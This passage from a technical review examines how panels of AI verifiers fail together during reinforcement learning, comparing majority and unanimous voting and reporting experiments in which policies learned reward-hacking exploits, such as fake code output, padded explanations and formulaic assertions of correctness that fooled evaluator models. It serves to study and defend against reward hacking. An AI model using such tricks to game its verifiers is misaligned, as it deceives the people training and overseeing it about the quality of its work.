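| All three verifiers | 0 | 80 |
| Exactly two | 240 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 120 | 360 |
| None | 640 | 560 |

In both panels φ is 0.25 on these responses, which makes three verifiers worth two independent votes. But in panel A the false-positive rate is 24% under majority voting and 0% under all-must-pass, while in panel B it is 8% under both rules. A trainer therefore can't use the effective number of votes to choose between the rules, or even to determine whether requiring the third pass removes any false positives.

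Chen also measured how much this matters for real models, using their answers to problems instead of their verdicts on other models' work. All 67 models failed 17 (5.2%) of 330 problems from MATH-500. A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%, and one fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3%. The prediction from the average correlation was accurate for a pool of two but fell further below the true rate as the pool grew. For all 67 models, the true rate was about 2.5 times the prediction, though with only 17 such problems, the 90% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.7 to 3.4.

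Joint failure also depended on question format. On 79 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers, the models never all failed on the same question. When they had to write their own answers to the same questions, they all failed on 10. A pass/fail verdict is a choice between two options, so joint failure could be rarer among verifiers than among models solving problems. But Kohli's judges also chose from fixed labels, and all nine failed together on 5.1% of items.

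A designer can measure the rate of unanimous false passes directly by collecting responses known to be incorrect and counting how many all the verifiers pass. If none of about 300 such responses passes unanimously, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

The verifiers' own outputs can't replace those known answers. Afrin and Shihab, who cite Chen's result, prove this for numerical scores. If every judge overrates a response by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the response were that much better. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share.

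### Programs and models that fail together

Krishna Ladha's *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (1992) showed that when votes are correlated, the majority vote still becomes reliable as a panel grows if the average covariance between votes is small enough. A panel whose φ stays near 0.39 as it grows doesn't meet that condition.

In N-version programming, a software engineering method, several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the programs decides the output. The method assumes that the teams make mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, then ran each version on a million random inputs.

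Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight failed at once. If the failures had been independent, we would expect about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

The faults that Knight and Leveson traced look like ordinary human errors. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so separating the programmers hadn't stopped them from making the same mistakes.

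Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the study with AI coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 23 versions in each of three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 passed the acceptance test. Shape of Code calculates that independent failures would have coincided on between 6 and 57 inputs, depending on the language. The actual number was about 425 in each language.

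Language models also tend to give the same wrong answer, which is stronger agreement than failing on the same question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. Some of the difference probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

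Models that shared a developer or an architecture had more overlap in their errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for who built them. Replacing every verifier on a panel with a more accurate model should reduce the number of errors, but the remaining errors may overlap more.

Their study also shows how this produces false positives. When one model marked another's answers, it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. Judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own company. A policy and its verifiers can also share errors, and a second verifier with the same misconception then adds nothing.

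### Better ways of counting the votes

If some votes mostly repeat others, a method that accounts for this might recover some of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried two established methods. One weights each judge by its accuracy, which requires correct labels, and the other, Dawid–Skene, estimates the judges' error rates from their votes alone. At best they closed about 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one, and on MNLI Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain majority. A third method, which used the correlations directly, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but fell 2.5 points below the majority on AlphaNLI.

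*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains. Its method treats each judge's score as a mixture of the response's true quality and hidden factors that sway several judges together, such as the response's length. It estimates both from the pattern of scores, without correct labels. The largest reported error reduction, 26.8%, is relative to majority voting on a task with numerical ratings. Averaging the judges' scores removed 19% of the error on that task, and CARE's error was about 9% lower than the average's.

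Their results on classification and preference tasks are closer to pass/fail verdicts. The table gives the accuracy of two versions of CARE.

| Dataset | Majority | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
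| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat majority voting on all six datasets, by 3 to 21 points. CARE-SVD did worse than majority voting on three of them, so modelling the correlation doesn't guarantee an improvement.

These results don't necessarily contradict Kohli's. Zhao and colleagues used 11 to 20 small judges, with at most 14 billion parameters each, and their method could use graded scores, while Kohli's judges gave only labels. They also measured gains over other ways of combining judges, whereas Kohli measured how much of the gap to independence remained. Kohli argues that CARE would face the same limit but didn't test it. Weighting helps when some judges avoid an error that others share, but when every judge passes a wrong response, no weighting of pass/fail votes can distinguish it from a correct response that they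 all passed.

Most of this evidence comes from classification and multiple-choice questions, and none of it from rewards in training. Kohli warns that judges' errors might overlap more or less on tasks such as code review. Li and Hai studied something closer to a verifier's job. They asked 28 language models to approve or reject mathematical solutions, programs, factual claims and answers to trick questions, collecting 174,384 votes. Judges from different families were still substantially correlated on both good and bad cases. Sampling the same model several times gave votes so alike that a majority of three was hardly better than a single vote, which fits ZeroGUI's results with its four queries.

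Li and Hai then used half of the items to choose the best k for each panel and tested it on the other half, using different relative weights for false positives and false negatives. Always using a majority gave an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing k from the weights and the judges' error rates, as if the judges were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Also accounting for the correlations changed the chosen k in 41% of cases but reduced the loss only to 50.77. Using the weights and error rates therefore reduced the loss by over four times as much as modelling the correlations did.

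Zhao and colleagues also tested the kind of shared error that matters most for training. They replaced answers with single symbols and stock phrases that fool model judges, such as "Thought process:". Majority voting passed 44% to 67% of these empty answers, depending on the phrase. CARE-Tensor cut the rate to zero for two of the six phrases and to 37–50% for the other four. They report no true-positive rate for this test, so it is unclear how many correct answers the method would have rejected. The test also used a fixed list of phrases, while a policy in training can keep trying new ones.

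## Planted verifier errors: when training learns a false positive

A verifier error that affects 1% of responses at the start of training may affect nearly all of them later. To study this, Egashira and colleagues built a verifier with faults they chose and trained models against it.

### An arithmetic verifier with known faults

The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. A program can compute the right answer, so the researchers could record true accuracy throughout training while the faulty verifier supplied the rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO. The table shows how often each model answered new problems correctly after training.

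| Planted fault | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers written in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
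| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning. Qwen ended within 3.4 points of the fault-free run in all three random cases, though OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier marked half of the model's correct answers wrong.

Rejecting right answers for their format did little harm either, because the models could switch to another format. In an extreme test, the verifier failed every right answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to add repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

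False positives with a pattern harmed training much more. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all the responses in a group then had the same reward, and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo.

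Training with the "python" fault lowered Qwen from 20.6% to 0.6%. The pattern was the same across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

### Why one keyword did more harm than another

Both models changed their usual answers by more than adding the accepted word. The model trained with "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. The model trained with "python" wrote something that looked like computer code and made up the output.

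Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a feature's conditional advantage:

C = (1/|S|) × Σ A*ᵢ, summed over the responses i in S

S is the set of responses that contain the feature, and A*ᵢ is the advantage that response i would get from a perfect verifier. C is positive if responses with the feature are right more often than the others in their groups.

They then planted about 60 different three-word phrases, one per training run. Four of the runs show how C and the phrase's initial frequency work together.

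| Accepted phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of responses before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

The last two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage. The rarer one had little effect, because the policy learned to answer correctly without it. The more common one came to dominate the responses, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. Phrases that accompanied correct work spread even when they were rare. Accuracy then levelled off, because every response containing the phrase earned a reward, whether it was right or wrong.

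Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The four runs don't fit a single product well. The product is about −0.008 for "Let me verify" and about +0.011 for "add the first", yet accuracy was higher with "Let me verify". Egashira and colleagues treat the two quantities as separate factors, which fits the runs better.

How often a phrase appears depends on the policy as well as the phrase. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

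A fault can also be too unreliable to exploit. When "python" triggered a pass only half the time, training was close to the fault-free run. At 80%, learning was much slower but didn't fully collapse. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses perfect verdicts, so it doesn't change with how often the fault works. A simpler explanation is that a right answer always received a reward of 1, while a wrong answer with the keyword received 0.5 on average. An exploit doesn't have to be blocked completely, as long as correct answers receive clearly more reward.

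### Errors that add up and errors that stay put

A feature that triggers a false positive on every question is reinforced on every question. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* explains why this consistency matters more than the error rate. GRPO adds up the updates from many prompts and applies the total to shared parameters. If the number of prompts quadruples, the part of the update that all prompts share grows fourfold, while random errors only double because they partly cancel. Errors with a common direction also grow fourfold, so a larger batch doesn't shrink them relative to the shared update.

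Flipping 20% of rewards at random left the update's direction intact, though it shrank the expected update to 60% of its full size, which slows learning. Flipping the same share by a rule changed the direction. The rule reversed the verdicts on the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, so every prompt pushed the model towards short answers.

The comparison used only updates computed at the start of training, with no training runs on the flipped rewards. A shared error can also be weak. An off-the-shelf reward model had preferences that recurred across prompts, yet its update scored 0.982 out of 1 for agreement with the true update.

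The errors from Zhang's leaky code tests didn't build up during training. False positives made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. They accounted for 45.9% of rewards on the exercises Zhang had flagged as leaky and 2.1% on the rest. On the exercise with the most confirmed wrong programs, all 55 were different, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, so there was no single trick for training to spread. There was no growth in a follow-up run twice as long either.

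Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested which errors carry over to new questions. They trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", which earned a reward of 0.5. One artificial grader accepted 35% of wrong answers, selected without any pattern. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers on the training questions but 35–36% on new ones, which is what chance would give. The model had memorised particular wrong answers without learning anything general from them.

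Rejecting correct answers to a whole kind of question had a much wider effect. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of them.

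In another test they edited only the verdicts on those twelve answers. Accepting all twelve led the model to refuse 5% of the former-state capitals it knew, while rejecting all twelve led it to refuse 90%. False negatives had a mild effect in the arithmetic experiments, where the policy could still earn a reward by giving the same answer in another format or language, whereas here it could earn 0.5 by giving up.

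Voting didn't solve the problem. A majority vote of five judges, adjusted to be equally strict, still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two trained models refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they knew. Yue and Vance didn't train with unanimity. With the same judges at the same thresholds, a unanimous vote would reject every answer the majority rejected, and possibly more.

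### Which exploit a policy finds first

Some responses with no real content pass many judges, but a policy can only learn to use one if it sometimes produces it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), a pattern's exposure is the number of rewards it can expect in one training step:

exposure = responses per step × share showing the pattern × share of those that the judge passes

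If 4% of 256 responses show a pattern and the judge passes half of those, the exposure is about 5.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one of seven judges as the only source of reward. The model almost never produced the patterns on its own, so they first added examples to its fine-tuning data at different rates. At least one pattern took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest initial frequency in only 2. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs.

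All 12 runs used hard prompts. Early in training, the judges passed about a fifth of the responses to hard prompts and nearly two thirds of the responses to easy ones, so each rewarded exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on an easy prompt.

Exposure predicted only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it. In two repeat runs, Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the pattern that had originally taken hold. A different one took hold instead, delayed by only 10 or 20 steps.

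For a panel, the formula uses the voting rule's pass rate instead of a single judge's. Suppose three judges each pass the pattern on 60% of questions. If they do so independently, a majority passes it on 65% of questions and all three pass it on 22%, so the exposure is 6.6 under majority voting and 2.2 under unanimity. If the judges all pass it on the same 60% of questions, the exposure is 6.1 under either rule.

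It also matters whether a verifier's mistakes are false positives or false negatives. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. A program could work out exactly which facts about the request had determined the decision. One faulty verifier checked whether an explanation cited enough facts but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant facts. In one example from late in training, it cited eight facts when only three had determined the decision.

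By the end of training, the faulty verifier gave the explanations an average score of 0.94. Their true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67, while training with the exact score raised it to 0.87. Faults that kept good explanations ranked above bad ones did no harm. The verifiers gave graded scores rather than pass/fail verdicts. The size of the damage also varied a lot when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other setups.

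Adding a verifier that rejects irrelevant facts would block this exploit under the all-must-pass rule, but under majority voting, two verifiers with the original fault would outvote it.

### An exploit that fools two verifiers or all three

A toy model with invented numbers shows how much this difference can matter during training. It uses the three independent verifiers from the earlier example, which each pass 80% of correct responses and 20% of ordinary wrong ones. At the start, 10% of the policy's responses are correct, 89% are ordinary wrong responses and 1% are exploits. An exploit is a wrong response that either two or all three of the verifiers always pass.

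Each type of response grows if its reward is above average and shrinks if it is below:

rate of change of xᵢ = η × xᵢ × (Rᵢ − R̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of responses of type i, Rᵢ is their average reward, R̄ is the average reward over all responses, and η is the learning rate. Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe natural selection. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that several standard learning rules follow it when their steps are very small.

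The equation implies that the ratio of exploits to correct responses grows at a rate of η times the difference between their rewards. The table gives the results, with time in units of 1/η.

| Verifiers fooled | Rule | Reward for correct work | Reward for the exploit | Highest share of correct responses | Time until half of responses are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Majority | 0.896 | 1 | 81% | 22 |
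| Two | All must pass | 0.512 | 0.2 | Approaches 100% | Never |
| All three | Majority | 0.896 | 1 | 81% | 22 |
| All three | All must pass | 0.512 | 1 | 35% | 5.6 |

If the exploit fools two of the three verifiers, majority voting rewards it every time. Most of the panel is wrong about these responses, so voting makes the error worse, as in the reversal of Condorcet's theorem. Under all-must-pass, the third verifier rejects the exploit 80% of the time, and the exploit's share never rises above 1.3%.

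If the exploit fools all three verifiers, both rules reward it every time, and it eventually takes over. Majority voting gives correct work a reward of 0.896, so the exploit leads by 0.104. Under all-must-pass it leads by 0.488, so it gains on correct work 4.7 times as fast. Stopping training at the best moment would give a policy that is correct 81% of the time under majority voting, compared with 35% under all-must-pass.

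On a fixed set of responses, an error that fools every verifier sets a minimum false-positive rate. Here the error starts in only 1% of responses but becomes more common during training. Requiring unanimous agreement speeds this up by withholding rewards from the correct responses that compete with the error.

The same problem arises with an exploit that works only half the time. Such an exploit failed to spread in the arithmetic experiment because correct answers always received a reward of 1. If it passed the whole panel half the time, it would average 0.5 under either rule. Correct work would average 0.896 under majority voting but only 0.512 under all-must-pass, where it would barely outscore the exploit.

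### How far the model holds

The ratio of 4.7 depends on how often the verifiers pass correct work. In *CUARewardBench*, the three judges' errors overlapped, and all-must-pass rewarded 57% of successful attempts while majority rewarded 86%. An exploit that fooled all three judges would gain about three times as fast under all-must-pass as under majority. With independent verifiers that each pass 95% of correct responses, the ratio would be about 20, but the exploit's lead over correct responses would be much smaller under both rules, at 0.143 for all-must-pass and 0.007 for majority.

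GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, a step the model leaves out. With groups of eight, counting those in which every response gets the same reward, the ratio is 5.3 at the starting shares. It falls to 4.0 when 90% of responses are correct and 1% are exploits.

The division also gives exploits a larger advantage under all-must-pass than under majority voting on prompts the policy already handles well. If the policy gets a prompt right 75% of the time, majority voting passes about 70% of its responses and all-must-pass about 39%. By the formula that Lyu and colleagues use, a rewarded exploit in such a group has an advantage of 0.62 under majority voting and 1.18 under all-must-pass. In their experiments, the policy learned exploits only where few responses passed, and all-must-pass reduces the number that pass.

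The growth equation is a larger simplification. Rad and colleagues derive it for a version of GRPO that penalizes moving too far from the current policy in one step. Without that penalty, the growth of a response type also depends on how common it already is, so a rare exploit starts slowly. If 10% of responses are correct, an exploit that fools all three verifiers gains on correct responses only once it makes up about 8.6% of responses under majority or 4.6% under all-must-pass.

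An exploit that starts at 1% therefore declines relative to correct work at first under both rules. Once the ordinary wrong responses have disappeared, it starts to gain, and the ratio between the two rules is still 4.7. But at a 1% share, it gains about 50 times more slowly than in the simpler version, so a short training run might end before the exploit mattered.

The experiments also test the assumption that each type of response grows only because of its own rewards. A wrong program that passes the tests earns the same reward as a right one, so under the model, their ratio should stay constant. In Zhang's results, it nearly did.

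The "python" result doesn't fit the simple model. The faulty verifier gave the same reward to right answers and to any response with the keyword, so the simple model predicts that Qwen's accuracy could not fall below its starting level of 20.6%, but it fell to 0.6%. This is probably because writing fake code is the same behaviour on every problem, so rewarding it on one problem also encourages it on the others, while each right answer is different. The simple model probably underestimates how quickly such a trick spreads.

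No experiment here tests the model's central prediction, that rejecting more correct work helps an exploit spread. The closest evidence comes from runs in which Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted a keyword and also rejected a common answer format. Adding the second fault changed little, but the policy could avoid that format, which it can't do with a strict panel's random rejections.

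Qwen and OLMo responded differently when the "Certainly" fault was combined with the rejection of English answers. Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped using the keyword and learned the task after a delay. OLMo collapsed completely, although "Certainly" alone had left it at 54.3%. These results are consistent with the prediction for only one of the two models.

Egashira and colleagues also tried using a perfect verifier on some training steps. Using it once every ten steps recovered most of the accuracy lost to near misses and "Certainly". Once every ten steps didn't prevent the "python" collapse, but every second step did. In most cases the policy kept the feature the faulty verifier accepted and learned to combine it with correct work.

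In the simple model, an exploit that fools all three verifiers stops gaining on correct work if a perfect verifier replaces the panel on at least one in ten steps under majority voting, or at least one in three under all-must-pass.

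## Ensembles of evaluators under long training

Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced the faults that their models learned to exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) introduced no faults, but after enough training their policy still found wrong answers that fooled a panel of four language models.

### Four evaluators and a late collapse

The task was GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The evaluator model's prompt contained the problem, the policy's solution and its final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" It didn't include the true answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". In the first experiment, the policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, acted as its own evaluator.

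Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the accuracy of a run with rewards based on the true answers. When Rentschler and Roberts kept training far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic. Some repeatedly restated the final answer or included the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one problem, a customer has ordered $15 of food and needs to reach $18 for free delivery, so the right answer is 3. The policy gave 12 as the answer before doing any arithmetic, then wrote "18 − 18 + 12 = 12" to justify it.

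Rentschler and Roberts then used four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the average of their log-probabilities. The reward rose more smoothly than before, but accuracy again improved and then collapsed. The policy had found templates that most of the evaluators scored highly.

Training worked better in further runs where the policy was again the only evaluator, but its evaluation prompt included the true answer for some of the questions. Accuracy stayed stable when the prompt included the answer for 10% of questions and declined only slightly at 1%, or about one question per batch of 96.

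### Why one firm "no" weighs so much

The average of four log-probabilities depends on their product:

¼ × (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄) = ¼ × log(p₁p₂p₃p₄)

If the four evaluators sampled their answers independently, the product of their "Yes" probabilities would be the probability that all four output "Yes". The reward therefore ranks responses by their chance of a unanimous pass, making it a graded version of the all-must-pass rule. The table compares it with counting votes and with averaging the probabilities.

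| Probabilities of "Yes" | Evaluators above 50% | Average probability | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 4 | 0.990 | −0.01 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.30 | 3 | 0.818 | −0.31 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 4 | 0.600 | −0.51 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 3 | 0.745 | −1.16 |

A majority vote would treat the second and fourth responses alike. With log-probabilities, the firm "no" puts the fourth response below one that all four evaluators find barely acceptable, but the mild "no" doesn't put the second response below it. The rule is therefore closer to all-must-pass than to majority, though it isn't a strict veto. This makes the collapse mainly evidence about strict rules, since the policy had to learn to keep nearly every evaluator from giving a firm "no", and did.

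Unlike pass/fail votes, log-probabilities rarely tie, so few groups lack a training signal, and the rule avoids much of the signal loss that strictness usually causes. But the policy can keep increasing its reward by making the evaluators more certain. Raising all four probabilities from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 0.095 to the reward, although a pass/fail panel would pass the response at either level.

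The logarithm may also help explain why showing the evaluator the true answer 1% of the time had such a large effect. Suppose the evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 on correct solutions and 0.999 on exploits, so that exploits earn about 0.05 more in log-probability. If it gives an exploit only 0.001 when it sees the true answer, the reward for that response is −6.9. A 1% chance of this lowers the exploit's average reward by about 0.07, which is more than its advantage. With pass/fail verdicts at the same rates, a check can lower an exploit's reward by at most 1, and the trainer would have to check about 4.7% of responses to cancel the advantage. Checking 1% may therefore be too little for a panel that votes.

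### Earlier ensembles of reward models

Researchers had already tested ensembles of reward models, which learn from comparisons between responses and give each new response a numerical score. A policy trained on these scores can over-optimize, meaning its scores keep rising while the true quality of its responses falls.

Common ways of combining scores have pass/fail counterparts. Taking the lowest score corresponds to requiring unanimous agreement, because every score is above a cutoff exactly when the lowest one is. In the same way, taking the median of an odd number of scores corresponds to majority voting.

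Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained five smaller reward models on its preference labels, flipping 25% of them in some experiments to imitate human disagreement. The five models differed only in their random seeds.

Coste and colleagues first had the ensemble choose the best of up to 12,500 responses to a prompt. Taking the lowest score prevented over-optimization with and without flipped labels, but taking the average did not prevent it when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, taking the lowest score reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it until they added a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

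The ensemble's disagreements suggest why strictness helped. With flipped labels and the average score as the reward, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training, so the policy was moving towards responses that some of the models overrated. When the reward included a penalty for disagreement, the variance grew only about 20%.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles do better when their reward models are more diverse. At each model size, they pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times per task, producing 25 reward models per task. They then compared ensembles built from a single pretrained model with ensembles built from different ones.

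Ensembles worked better when their reward models were pretrained separately. In one test, reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen summary beat the starting model's summary 90.0% of the time with a separately pretrained ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

Using an ensemble of evaluators didn't remove the errors that all its members shared. After reinforcement learning, about half of an assistant's answers were lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Training another summarizer for factual accuracy made its summaries shorter and less likely to include numbers. Every member of the ensemble scored these changes as improvements.

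The same reward models often disagreed in other cases. Two models with different pretraining chose different responses from the same set of 16 more than half the time. A panel whose members often disagree can therefore still have shared blind spots.

The two papers also differ on the lowest-score rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it performed worse overall than the alternatives, and that averaging usually performed best or close to it. Stricter rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the Reddit task.

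Part of the explanation is that Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, examined specific exploits, and trained each policy roughly to convergence. Coste and colleagues tracked scores during training, when a policy may not yet have exploited everything it could.

The gold model probably matters too. Coste and colleagues counted a response as good if the gold model scored it highly. If the gold model and the models trained on its preferences all favoured lists, lists would count as real quality. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar effect when they evaluated the policies with a larger reward model trained on the same human data as the ensemble. It detected less reward hacking than PaLM 2, which wasn't trained on that data.

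The results therefore conflict less than they appear to. Taking the lowest score blocks errors that only some members make, which were the main problem in the first study. The second study looked for errors that all members made, and no rule for combining their scores could remove those.

### Shared errors and the size of the search

Afrin and Shihab express this distinction mathematically. In the simplest version of their model, judge j's score for a response is

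scoreⱼ = quality + offsetⱼ + c + uⱼ

The offset is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which response wins. The error c is shared by all the judges, and uⱼ is specific to judge j. If these errors are independent of one another, then with n judges

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/n

expected disagreement = (n − 1)/n × Var(u)

The second formula assumes that the judges have the same offset. Adding judges reduces only the part of the error that is specific to each judge, and disagreement between judges measures only that part.

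Now suppose a system samples K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. Let v be the variance of the average error, and assume that extreme errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution. To bound the largest error, Afrin and Shihab use the fact that, for any positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the K individual exponentials. Taking expectations and logarithms gives

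expected largest error ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). On average, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by at most this amount plus the offset, and its true quality is at most 2√(2v log K) below that of the best response in the sample.

The table gives the bound for judges whose errors have a variance of 1, of which 0.4 is shared. The 0.4 is close to the average correlation among Kohli's nine judges.

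| Judges | Variance of average error | Best of 8 | Best of 64 | Best of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.04 | 2.88 | 4.08 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 1.47 | 2.08 | 2.94 |
| Unlimited | 0.40 | 1.29 | 1.82 | 2.58 |

Five judges choosing among 64 responses have about the same bound as one judge choosing among eight. The bound grows slowly with the number of responses, K, and doubling it requires raising K to the fourth power, for instance from 8 to 4,096. But it keeps growing even with unlimited judges, because adding judges doesn't remove the error they share.

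Afrin and Shihab also tested real judges on GSM8K. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and at least one solution was correct for 44 of the problems. The best single judge chose a correct solution for 9 problems. Ranking solutions by the average of five judges' scores produced a correct choice for 12 problems, and ranking them by the lowest of the five scores did so for 13. CARE, which models the judges' shared errors, did so for 11. None of the other methods was clearly better or worse than the average, but with so few correct choices the test could have missed a real difference.

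### What carries over to pass/fail votes

The proof that judges' scores can't reveal a shared error also applies to votes, because a unanimous pass looks the same whether the response is right or every verifier has made the same mistake.

The √log K bound is much less useful for votes. A pass/fail reward can overstate a wrong response by at most 1, however many responses the system searches, so a bound above 1 gives no information. Afrin and Shihab had this problem when they tried to bound the error on GSM8K, where an answer is either right or wrong. All 855 of their bounds reached the largest possible error.

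For a panel that votes, a more useful measure is the chance that at least one of K wrong responses passes, which is 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ if each passes independently with probability f. In the earlier example, requiring all three verifiers to pass a response gives an f of 0.8% if their errors are independent and 5.4% if 5% of wrong responses always fool all three. With 64 wrong responses, the chance that at least one passes is 40% in the first case and 97% in the second. A larger search makes it almost certain that some wrong response will pass, even though it doesn't make any single error worse.

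Training also goes further than picking the best of K responses, because each update changes which responses the policy produces next. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay within the same limits throughout. A policy that learns an exploit can break that condition, as in the runs by Rentschler and Roberts. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection did, and led to outright declines in quality.

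### Audits as outside information

If votes can't reveal a shared error, detecting it requires another source of information about correctness. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for pass/fail training. Even a log of every prompt, response, verdict and parameter update would look the same whether all the passing responses were right or some were wrong, because the true answers play no part in training. A monitor that uses only the log would therefore be equally likely to raise an alarm in either case.

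Moya and colleagues also prove that no method based on the log alone can guarantee fewer false positives without also making correct responses less likely. Recording each panel member's vote separately wouldn't change this, since those votes don't contain the true answers either. The proof only rules out guarantees that hold without further assumptions, so practical monitors may still be possible. A reader who recognises the mistake in "18 − 18 + 12 = 12", for example, is using knowledge from outside the log.

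Their analysis also explains how an exploit can gain on correct work even when both earn the same reward, which the simple growth model for planted errors couldn't do. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to change to make exploits, correct responses and rejected responses more likely. If q is the share of passing responses that are exploits, q grows when

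(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive when favouring correct responses over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct responses. The second term grows with q when the directions are held fixed, so exploits can spread faster as they become more common.

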